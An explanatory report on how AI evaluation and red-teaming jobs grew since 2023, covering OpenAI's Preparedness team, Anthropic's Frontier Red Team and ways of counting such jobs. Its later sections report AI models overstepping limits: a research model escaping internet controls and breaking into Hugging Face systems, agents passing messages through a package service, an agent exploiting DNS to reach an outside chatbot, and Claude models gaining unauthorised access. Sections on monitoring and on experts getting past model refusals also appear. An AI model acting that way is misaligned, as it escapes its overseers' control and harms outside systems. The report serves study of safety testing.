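# The growth of AI evaluation and red-teaming jobs since 2023

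## Evaluation and red-teaming work, and how its growth can be counted

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Red-teaming is the related practice of deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. Both focus on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Much of the work is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act harmfully on its own. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections, and governments use them to learn what the models can do.

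At the start of 2023, very few people evaluated or red-teamed AI systems for a living. By 2026, AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations were all hiring for this work. The occupation's growth is hard to measure because published figures count different things, and because "red-teamer" can mean either a salaried engineer or a chemist who once spent ten hours helping a company.

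### What an evaluator does

Evaluators start with a threat and trace how something a model can do, such as writing certain kinds of code, could lead to a real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this step risk modelling in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Staff then use the path they have traced to decide the details of the test. For example, if the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should look like ones an inexperienced person would type.

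Next the evaluator builds tasks. For hacking, a common format is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a flag hidden in a target computer system. For other fields, the task may be a set of open-ended questions with a marking scheme that specialists wrote. Testing directly for large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators often use a proxy instead and then have to show that it is a fair one. They also need human results for comparison. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, pays contractors to do its tasks and times them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its best-known measure took those contractors eight hours or less, and METR had to look for longer ones as models improved.

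The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance, which is probably the least obvious part of the job. A model often fails for trivial reasons. It refuses on ethical grounds, a bug cuts off the instructions, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR's guidelines for evaluators (2024) call such failures spurious and tell evaluators to fix them wherever they appear, even in the final test. Other failures are real, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. The evaluator tries to fix these on a practice set of tasks, and any that remain on the separate test set count against the model. Some failures fall between the two because a fix for one kind of task would hurt performance on another, and METR leaves the evaluator some choice in handling them. Elicitation matters because users, thieves or the developer's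 own staff may later improve the model in the same ways, and because a developer could in principle have tuned its model to fail the test. METR admitted at the time that it had not yet run a full evaluation under these guidelines and described them as reasoned guesses.

Scoring a captured flag is mechanical, but written answers need a human expert or a second AI model to grade them against the marking scheme. Evaluators must first check the second model's grades against those of experts. Somebody also has to read the transcripts. METR's guidelines treat scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated tries at one task as a warning that the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. The final report should explain why the model failed particular tasks, list any such warnings, and declare that the evaluators know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically.

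Nobody does all of this every week. A 2026 METR job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, gives a fair picture of the later stages: connecting new models to METR's software, running them, checking results, drawing graphs, writing conclusions for regulators and for the documents that developers publish with a model, and managing several live tests at once. Much of the job is software engineering. In an earlier hiring notice, METR asked engineers to imagine a hundred agents (models that act through software tools) running in parallel on different tasks.

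Release dates determine how long testers have to evaluate a model. AISI's staff estimated that a light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report, and that a full round with expert red-teaming can take several weeks. Some testers told Axios that they now had days before a release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### How red-teaming differs, and who does it

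Evaluations often report a rate, such as the percentage of tasks a model solved, whereas red-teamers try to find out whether a failure exists at all, which a single example can prove. *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024), from the London evaluator Apollo Research, makes this distinction and adds that a red-teamer's finding does not show how often ordinary users would encounter the same behaviour. The guide also separates capability tests, which check whether a model can do something, from alignment tests, which check whether it is inclined to.

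Expert red-teaming at AISI takes two forms. A specialist may take the model through the fixed steps of a crime to see where it helps, or start from a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model gets. Both forms take many hours of human work, so testers cover less than automated tests do and usually try each scenario only once.

Employers disagree on whether red-teaming is part of evaluation. Apollo Research counts it as one kind of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, leaves it out of its best-practice document on evaluations. People who do much the same work may therefore hold different job titles, and a search for either title alone will miss some of them.

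A bigger problem in counting jobs is separating salaried staff from temporary experts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a campaign with outside experts runs. The company's staff make the first choice of areas to test, pick the experts, decide whether they see the model with or without its safeguards, and supply the instructions and the interface. The experts test the model and hand back their prompts and the outputs, with a category, a risk rating and a note on how they arrived at it. Staff turn the useful findings into tests that they can run again on the next model. By then most of the experts have gone back to their universities or law firms, and the lasting jobs are held by the people who organised the campaign and maintain the tests.

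### The field before mid-2023

The term "red team" dates from the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team played the Soviets (Ray, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*). Computer security people borrowed the term, and it spread from them to AI. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Meta followed in 2019 and Google early in 2023, according to *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Shrivastava, 2023). Shrivastava interviewed the heads of these teams and of a similar one at the chipmaker Nvidia. The teams worked like security staff, trying to extract personal data from models, corrupting training data to see what would happen, and looking for ways past content filters. Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia told her that the number of security professionals who could do this was "vanishingly small".

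Little in that tradition prepared anyone to judge whether a model could help a chemist design a nerve agent, so OpenAI recruited outside experts. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, records that recruitment began in August 2022 and that OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with advanced degrees and ties to English-speaking Western countries.

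Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, spoke to more than a dozen of OpenAI's testers. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and, with add-on tools, to find somewhere to have it made. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, looked for prejudice. Paul Röttger, then a doctoral student at Oxford, asked for extremist recruitment messages and similar material. He told Sifted that he would report a harmful answer, wait for OpenAI to deal with it, and then try again.

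Murgia found that each expert worked between 10 and 40 hours over several months, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For fifty people, that makes 500 to 2,000 hours in total, so the best-known red team of the period did at most as much work as one person working full time for a year. If OpenAI paid everyone $100 an hour, it spent between $50,000 and $200,000 on their work.

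OpenAI also arranged for ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, to run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, had started the group alone in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (the forerunner of AISI) and OpenAI's Preparedness team were both formed after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The baseline is therefore a few security-style teams inside large companies, one very young specialist group, and many part-timers. Any exact figure for it would be a guess.

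### Three kinds of employer

AI developers pay their testers out of sales and investors' money, and seldom publish how many they employ. Government institutes such as AISI are funded from public budgets, which are better documented, and their staff can use national-security information that others lack.

The rest are third-party evaluators, organisations outside both developers and government. Some, such as METR, are nonprofits that rely on donations. Others, such as EquiStamp, are businesses with customers or investors. Even evaluators that take no fees from developers are not fully separate from them. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure a model's use. Developers give this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore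 have to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Five measures and their faults

**Headcount** is an imprecise measure of evaluation and red-teaming work because it includes people who do no testing, such as accountants and policy staff at a specialist evaluator, or thousands of employees at a developer. Temporary workers distort the count more. Meta had 350 red-teamers for its Llama 2 model in 2023, but Shrivastava reports that only about 20 of them belonged to an internal team, and the rest were outside experts and contract workers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* mentions more than 100 outside testers, about double the number for GPT-4, but that increase need not have added anyone to the payroll.

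Reorganisation also makes growth hard to count. Microsoft's AI Red Team began with cybersecurity experts. According to Ray, it later joined with researchers from around the company who had been studying other harms from AI, and took on specialists such as a linguist and a neuroscientist. An outsider cannot tell how much of the team's growth was new employment and how much was existing staff changing teams.

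**Technical headcount**, which covers only researchers and engineers, comes closer to counting the people who do evaluation and red-teaming work, but it still depends on which roles are classed as technical. METR (2026), for example, lists a cloud infrastructure engineer under "Engineering & Research" in its vacancy feed. The job covers servers, networks, user accounts and some office IT. Large-scale testing would stop without such an engineer, but that person may never judge a model's answers.

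**Open vacancies** are public and easy to collect, but they are an imprecise measure of hiring. An employer may fill an advertised post late, never, or only to replace someone who left. The number of advertisements can also differ from the number of posts. The METR feed has included a "General Expression of Interest" since January 2023, but METR explains in the listing that this is closer to a roster of candidates which it reviews now and then, so there may be no job behind it. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* listing covers several researcher roles, because METR merged all incoming applications for them into it. Job boards also copy advertisements, so a careless search can find the same post two or three times.

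**Pay** should reflect how badly employers want people, but outsiders mostly see only advertised pay, which can be incomplete. METR offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 a year, excluding benefits, for its *Member of Technical Staff Research* role, and says it is open to paying exceptional researchers much more. A post at Apollo Research, listed on Effective Altruism's job site, the *Opportunities Board*, offers £100,000 to £200,000 plus equity, which outsiders can't easily value. An advertised range can also rise just because the employer now wants more senior people.

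**Budgets** are often the largest numbers and the least informative about jobs. They include spending on computing, which grows as tests get longer. They may also include grants that fund jobs at other organisations, and adding both organisations' budgets together counts that money twice. Some of the money may go to specialised purchases. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to build a harder hacking test responsibly, his company would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten of those would cost about as much as two of METR's engineers for a year. Budgets can also understate the resources used, because help in kind, such as the tokens that developers supply to METR, may not appear as spending.

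### Growth factor and doubling time

Employers started from different sizes and published their figures on different dates, so raw increases are hard to compare. Two simple quantities help. The growth factor is the later number divided by the earlier one. The doubling time is how long the number would take to double if it grew at a steady percentage rate:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

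Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

A hypothetical institute has 12 testers in January 2023 and 60 in July 2025, thirty months later. Its growth factor is 60 ÷ 12 = 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.609, so the doubling time is 30 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or roughly 13 months. If 15 of the 60 testers joined when another department's team moved in, excluding them lowers the growth factor to 3.75 and lengthens the doubling time to nearly 16 months.

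Doubling times are sensitive to errors in a small starting count. If the institute had started with 15 testers, three more than the record shows, its doubling time would be 15 months instead of 13, whereas an error of three in the final count would change it by less than half a month. Most employers in this field started small and kept poor public records of their early headcount, so the starting count tends to be both the least reliable number and the one that affects the result most. The formula also ignores everything that happened between its two dates. If the institute had reached 60 people within the first year and then hired nobody for eighteen months, its doubling time would still be 13 months.

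## OpenAI and its Preparedness team

When OpenAI tested GPT-4 for catastrophic misuse, it relied heavily on part-time outside experts. In October 2023 it announced a permanent team for this work, called Preparedness. The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, named Aleksander Madry as head, in charge of capability assessment, evaluations and internal red-teaming for frontier models. The team would cover persuasion aimed at individuals, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and adapting without help), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

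OpenAI gave no headcount. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Madry was on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that the team had two open posts, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. An OpenAI employee's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, listed two early members besides Madry. These sources identify three people and two vacancies, but there may have been others, so the starting count is too uncertain to calculate a growth factor. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAl*, Madry (2023) described the team as one he was still building.

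OpenAI also recruited through a competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse. It offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its models and said it would look for job candidates among the best entrants. It received hundreds of submissions. Winners described how AI might help someone crash planes through their radio frequencies, tamper with a patient's medication or set off a financial crisis. This work resembles the risk modelling that evaluators do. OpenAI published the winners' names but did not say whether it had hired any of them.

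### The Preparedness Framework

The team's other task was to write a safety framework, the policy that ties test results to decisions. OpenAI released the first version on 18 December 2023. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it limits the development or deployment of a model according to its risk level and sets up a Safety Advisory Group alongside the Preparedness team.

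OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under this second version, evaluators test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold in a given area of risk. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards to require. Management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

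Testers can assess the safeguards of a model rated High in the weeks before launch, but for a model rated Critical they need evidence during training. OpenAI rated no model Critical until September 2026, so its testers worked mainly towards release dates for nearly three years after the team's announcement.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted evaluations it could scale up and run more frequently. Automated tests let the same staff check more models, so more frequent testing does not necessarily require a bigger team.

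The 2025 revision also loosened the policy in places. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under the Framework, although about 70% of the entrants in its competition had raised it. The company also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without protections. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* connects that clause with competitive pressure. The clause matters for jobs because much of the testing exists to satisfy those requirements.

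### Changes of leadership, and the departures of 2024

Madry led the team for about nine months. OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024, as Rogelberg (2025) recounts in Fortune, and he stayed at the company as a researcher. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over Preparedness. Weng left OpenAI that November, and Quiñonero Candela became the company's head of recruiting in July 2025.

OpenAI disbanded two other safety teams in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, left in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. In October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

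Few of these were evaluation jobs. The Superalignment researchers did alignment research, looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people, and Brundage's group did mostly policy work. Weng's job came closest, since she ran the wider Safety Systems group, whose work included evaluations and safeguards. Madry stopped leading Preparedness but stayed at OpenAI. The events of 2024 are therefore good evidence of discontent among OpenAI's safety staff and of unstable leadership in Preparedness, but poor evidence that the company employed fewer testers.

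### The $555,000 vacancy

On 27 December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company was looking for a new Head of Preparedness. The advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a full-time post in the Safety Systems department, based in San Francisco.

The successful candidate would lead the development of capability evaluations, work out how each threat might lead to harm, and coordinate the safeguards. They would also make sure that test results informed launch decisions, and revise the Framework when new risks appeared. Much of the job was persuading other departments to adopt the team's work. OpenAI asked for deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and comfort making "high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty". It described the team as "small" but gave no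 headcount.

OpenAI presented the vacancy for a Preparedness leader as a response to rising AI capabilities. It wrote in the advertisement that it had already invested deeply in Preparedness and wanted a leader to expand the programme. Altman warned that the job would be stressful and mentioned cybersecurity and users' mental health among the harms to be reduced. The inclusion of mental health suggests that the job extends beyond the catastrophic risks the team focused on in 2023.

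According to eWeek's *Sam Altman*, the new head would probably also have to repair OpenAI's reputation. It pointed to the many mid-level and senior employees who had left in 2024 and 2025, some of whom said the company had lost sight of its mission. Rogelberg also discussed the vacancy alongside criticism from former safety leaders. These critical readings are compatible with the more generous one. The vacancy did not represent a new job, since Madry had held the same post two years earlier. OpenAI was replacing a leader about five months after Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting.

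OpenAI filled the position within six weeks. Dylan Scandinaro announced on 3 February 2026 that he was joining from Anthropic, in a post quoted in StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026). He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025, and before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic training data. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). The hire added nobody to the field as a whole unless Anthropic replaced him.

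### The disputed break-up of July 2026

OpenAI changed its reporting lines again within half a year. Chen (2026) wrote on 11 July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that the head of safety was leaving and that a single executive would take charge of both research and safety. Critics of such arrangements usually worry that the person responsible for building models will also judge whether they are safe. Supporters can answer that safety staff get earlier access to training decisions, which they would need for any model near the Critical threshold.

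Five weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the change as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which was updated on 18 August to include the company's response.

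The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team. If OpenAI moved some evaluators into other groups and kept a core under the old name, both sides could be describing the same event in good faith. The Preparedness team would have shrunk sharply, but the number of people running tests might not have changed. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without a published headcount from before or after July.

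OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework after the reorganisation and was still using its thresholds in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on compliance with new laws in California and the European Union, and had called the Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The breach, the pauses and the shelved model

Also in July, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, a research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages through an internal software-package service, which the model also used to reach the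 internet. OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research wrote independent reports.

Evaluators had always needed somewhere safe to run hacking tests, but after July, building and checking that environment became a large job of its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff reviewed the paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

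Astra, OpenAI's next major model, added to the team's workload. On 7 August the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and would expand its safety testing, as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

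The August pause created testing work directly, because OpenAI used the time to red-team its research environments and extend its monitoring. After more evaluations, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explained that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to get that rating, so it was also the first for which the Framework required safeguards during development.

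A second pause worked differently. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task used a flaw in the environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October while it investigated. During the pause, some evaluators presumably had less ordinary testing to do, while security staff and incident investigators had more work. A pause in training is therefore an unreliable sign of demand for testers.

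On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to an Associated Press story published in Japan Today as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is the clearest public evidence from 2026 that testers' findings could hold up a product. It also implies more work for testers, since any revised version would need testing again.

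### Safety cases and reviews

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies write. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Even a weaker version would need people to collect test results, explain what they do and do not establish, and investigate incidents in which a model went beyond its instructions.

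OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the path from training to release into three stages: research, internal deployment (staff use a model in their daily work) and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can advance only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people and software can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of real work from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Internal use raises the risk sharply because the versions staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required the alignment evaluation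 to be complete before internal use could start.

Public release requires a broader set of evaluations. OpenAI retests the safeguards against automated attacks, publishes the results in a system card, and has outsiders test its most capable models. Staff also review alerts from the internal stage to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Testing used to be concentrated before launch, but now runs from the first training steps until well after release.

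OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) groups alignment evaluation into fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to expose bad behaviour that the other methods missed.

### How much of the work became jobs

The documented hiring falls well short of a boom. For Preparedness itself, it consists mainly of the two vacancies and handful of early members in 2023, and Scandinaro's appointment in 2026. OpenAI described its new monitoring, security rules and evaluations at length in August without mentioning recruitment. It may well have hired testers that year, in Preparedness or elsewhere in Safety Systems, but a heavier workload doesn't prove that it did.

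OpenAI has also given much of the new work to AI. Its monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, so much of the spending goes on chips rather than wages. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment, work that human red-teamers would once have done. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon.

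People still handle the most serious alerts, and that has been a weak point. Under the August rules, on-call safety, security and research staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. When the agent reached the outside chatbot in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for at least two more hours. The changes that 日本時事新聞 reports are technical, though OpenAI may also have hired more reviewers. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers. Its general safeguards for research now also automatically halt the job and page security staff if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

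Some of the remaining work has gone to other employers. In November OpenAI took on embedded assessors from four outside organisations, and these assessors count towards those organisations' headcounts, not OpenAI's. People also continued to leave. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. His job was mainly to explain OpenAI's safety work to the public, so his resignation, like most of those in 2024, reduced the safety staff without clearly reducing the number of evaluators.

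## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. Its best-known testing group is the Frontier Red Team. More is publicly known about the size of this team than about the size of OpenAI's Preparedness team, because journalists reported its headcount twice within a year. Anthropic's job advertisements also described the work it wanted new staff to do.

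### The Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham helped found Anthropic's red team in 2022, according to *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). He had a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and had spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology. He still led the team in July 2026, when *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reported his appeal for common rules. OpenAI's Preparedness team had four leaders in a shorter period. Graham told Goldman that an ordinary security red team protects a company from outside attackers, whereas his protects society from the company's own models.

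Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early project on biological weapons, which involved more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts first defined what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate a model's answers would need to be to cause harm. They then learned to get past the model's refusals, using a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public product. Anthropic turned their knowledge into numerical tests that it could repeat on later models. It concluded that its models could sometimes give expert-level answers, and that the added danger was probably small but growing fairly fast.

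The project's 150 hours amounted to about four weeks of full-time work for one person, so it created little employment. But Anthropic finished with more experiments to run than it had at the start, and it advertised for technical researchers to build up a permanent team.

By December 2024 that team had grown to 11 people, according to Schechner of The Wall Street Journal. Two months later, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, by Heaton (2025), a team member in London, described small sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each sub-team worked out what a dangerous model would look like in its field, designed tests for it, ran them at scale and built safe demonstrations for officials and other outsiders. The autonomy researchers studied, for example, whether a model could improve itself or run a business.

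Heaton linked to seven job listings. Two were for work on autonomy, two on biosecurity and one on cybersecurity. The other two, one in the US and one in London, were for engineers to build and run the evaluations required by Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some listings offered the same role in different places, so there may have been fewer than seven positions.

Goldman put the team at about 15 researchers in September 2025, among them a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Growth from 11 to 15 in nine months gives a doubling time of roughly 20 months. Because the 15 is approximate, this estimate is uncertain. The doubling time would be 26 months if the true number was 14, and about 17 months if it was 16. Schechner's 11 people may also have included staff whom Goldman would not have called researchers.

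In March 2026 Anthropic combined the Frontier Red Team with its Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams to form the Anthropic Institute, led by Jack Clark, a co-founder who had previously run its policy division. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute at around 30 people. That total includes economists and social scientists from the other two teams, so comparing it with the earlier figures of 11 and 15 would suggest a doubling in six months that may not have happened. *Anthropic launches think tank amid Pentagon blacklist battle*, from the less established outlet AIChief, reported that Clark expected the Institute's staff to double every year. That growth would not necessarily add testers, as the three founding hires Anthropic named were to work on law and economics.

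The Frontier Red Team recruited in Britain and the United States in 2025, but its cyber post in 2026 was open only in San Francisco. Anthropic advertised the job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, at $320,000 to $850,000 a year, although a later copy of the advertisement gave the maximum as $485,000. The company still called the team "small". It listed building defensive tools as the first duty, including software that finds and repairs security flaws, detects malware or strengthens networks, followed by measuring how well models could hack. In one sample project, AI defenders would compete against AI attackers on a simulated network. Heaton's evaluation engineers were hired to run the tests that informed release decisions, whereas the cyber researcher would spend much of the time developing defences. A headcount of the Frontier Red Team therefore includes some work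 that isn't strictly evaluation.

Other vacancies that year were further removed from the team's early work on biology. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* concerned self-improving and highly autonomous systems, while *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Hardware Lead)* suggests an interest in physical machines. Anthropic also wanted a researcher on "emerging risks", the societal harms that models might cause over the next few years.

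By November 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. It did not list biosecurity, though "national security" may include it. Anthropic had not given up biological testing. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, revised the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Either the team continued the work under a broader label or colleagues elsewhere in the company took it over.

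### Safeguards and Alignment

At least two other groups at Anthropic employ people who test models, and their jobs are easy to confuse with those on the Frontier Red Team.

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the Safeguards team identifies how people might misuse the model, builds defences and responds to threats, and its staff come from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. When Goldman wrote, the Safeguards team reported to Anthropic's technical leadership, while the Frontier Red Team sat within policy. Safeguards also recruits red-teamers, for example through Anthropic's vacancy for a *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*. Roughly speaking, a Frontier Red Team researcher tests whether Claude knows enough to help someone make a weapon, while a Safeguards red-teamer tries to get that help from the version customers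 use.

In July 2026, Anthropic was hiring enforcement analysts for radiological and nuclear harms, chemicals and explosives, and financial fraud (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*). Pay was in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. Anthropic wanted applicants who knew the subject and could think like an attacker, and the work did not involve coding. These analysts need much of the same expertise as evaluators, but their main task is to stop harmful use, so a narrow count of evaluation jobs would leave them out.

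Some people who recruit for this work don't think it is the most important kind of safety work. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* argued that preventing misuse of Anthropic's own service reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than work on misaligned models does, partly because criminals could turn to stolen or openly downloadable models, which those defences do not cover.

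According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the Alignment team tests whether models stay honest and harmless under a broad range of conditions and helps design the oversight around them. Anthropic also has an alignment stress-testing group, which looks for evidence that the company's alignment plans will fail. Its members stated in *Introducing alignment stress testing at Anthropic* that they would not run the evaluations that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, one of them called the group a "second line of defense". The first line is the people who run the tests and build the protections, and the stress-testers read their reports and look for flaws.

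Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how the groups depend on each other. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems four times during cyber evaluations built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It then found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, so it widened the search to about 481 million, including everything from the Frontier Red Team.

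An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 150,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Hiring people to do this would have been impractical, so the number of transcripts checked is a poor guide to the number of staff needed. Anthropic still needed people to design the search, judge the four serious cases and tell the affected organisations.

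Anthropic advertises jobs in all three groups on the same vacancy list, *Join our team*, often with "Research Engineer" in the title. An outsider counting Anthropic's evaluators by job title would have trouble telling the three groups apart, or distinguishing them from engineers who train models to be better at cybersecurity.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early 2025, cybersecurity was one of the three specialities of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and no more urgent than the other two. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) rated Anthropic's models at around undergraduate level in cybersecurity and at expert level in some areas of biology. Anthropic judged that neither capability substantially raised national security risks.

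That summer the team tested Claude in hacking contests meant for people. Keane Lucas, a former US Air Force captain on the team, told the DEF CON hackers' convention that Claude had beaten many human competitors. Goldman reports that it had also made up flags and digressed into the philosophy of security. Anthropic noted on the team's blog that the best human teams still did better on the hardest challenges.

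Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, describes "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. A year earlier, the team's assessments had led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. With Mythos Preview, cyber capability affected who could use the model, so errors in measuring that capability had more serious consequences.

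Glasswing also produced work unlike an ordinary evaluation, because its partners were looking for flaws in real software. The tester in a capture-the-flag exercise plants the flag and knows when the model has found it, but the partners had no answer sheet for checking the model's reports, which might be wrong. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not reduced the overall risk enough. It wrote that finding flaws had become easier than ever and named verification as a remaining difficulty.

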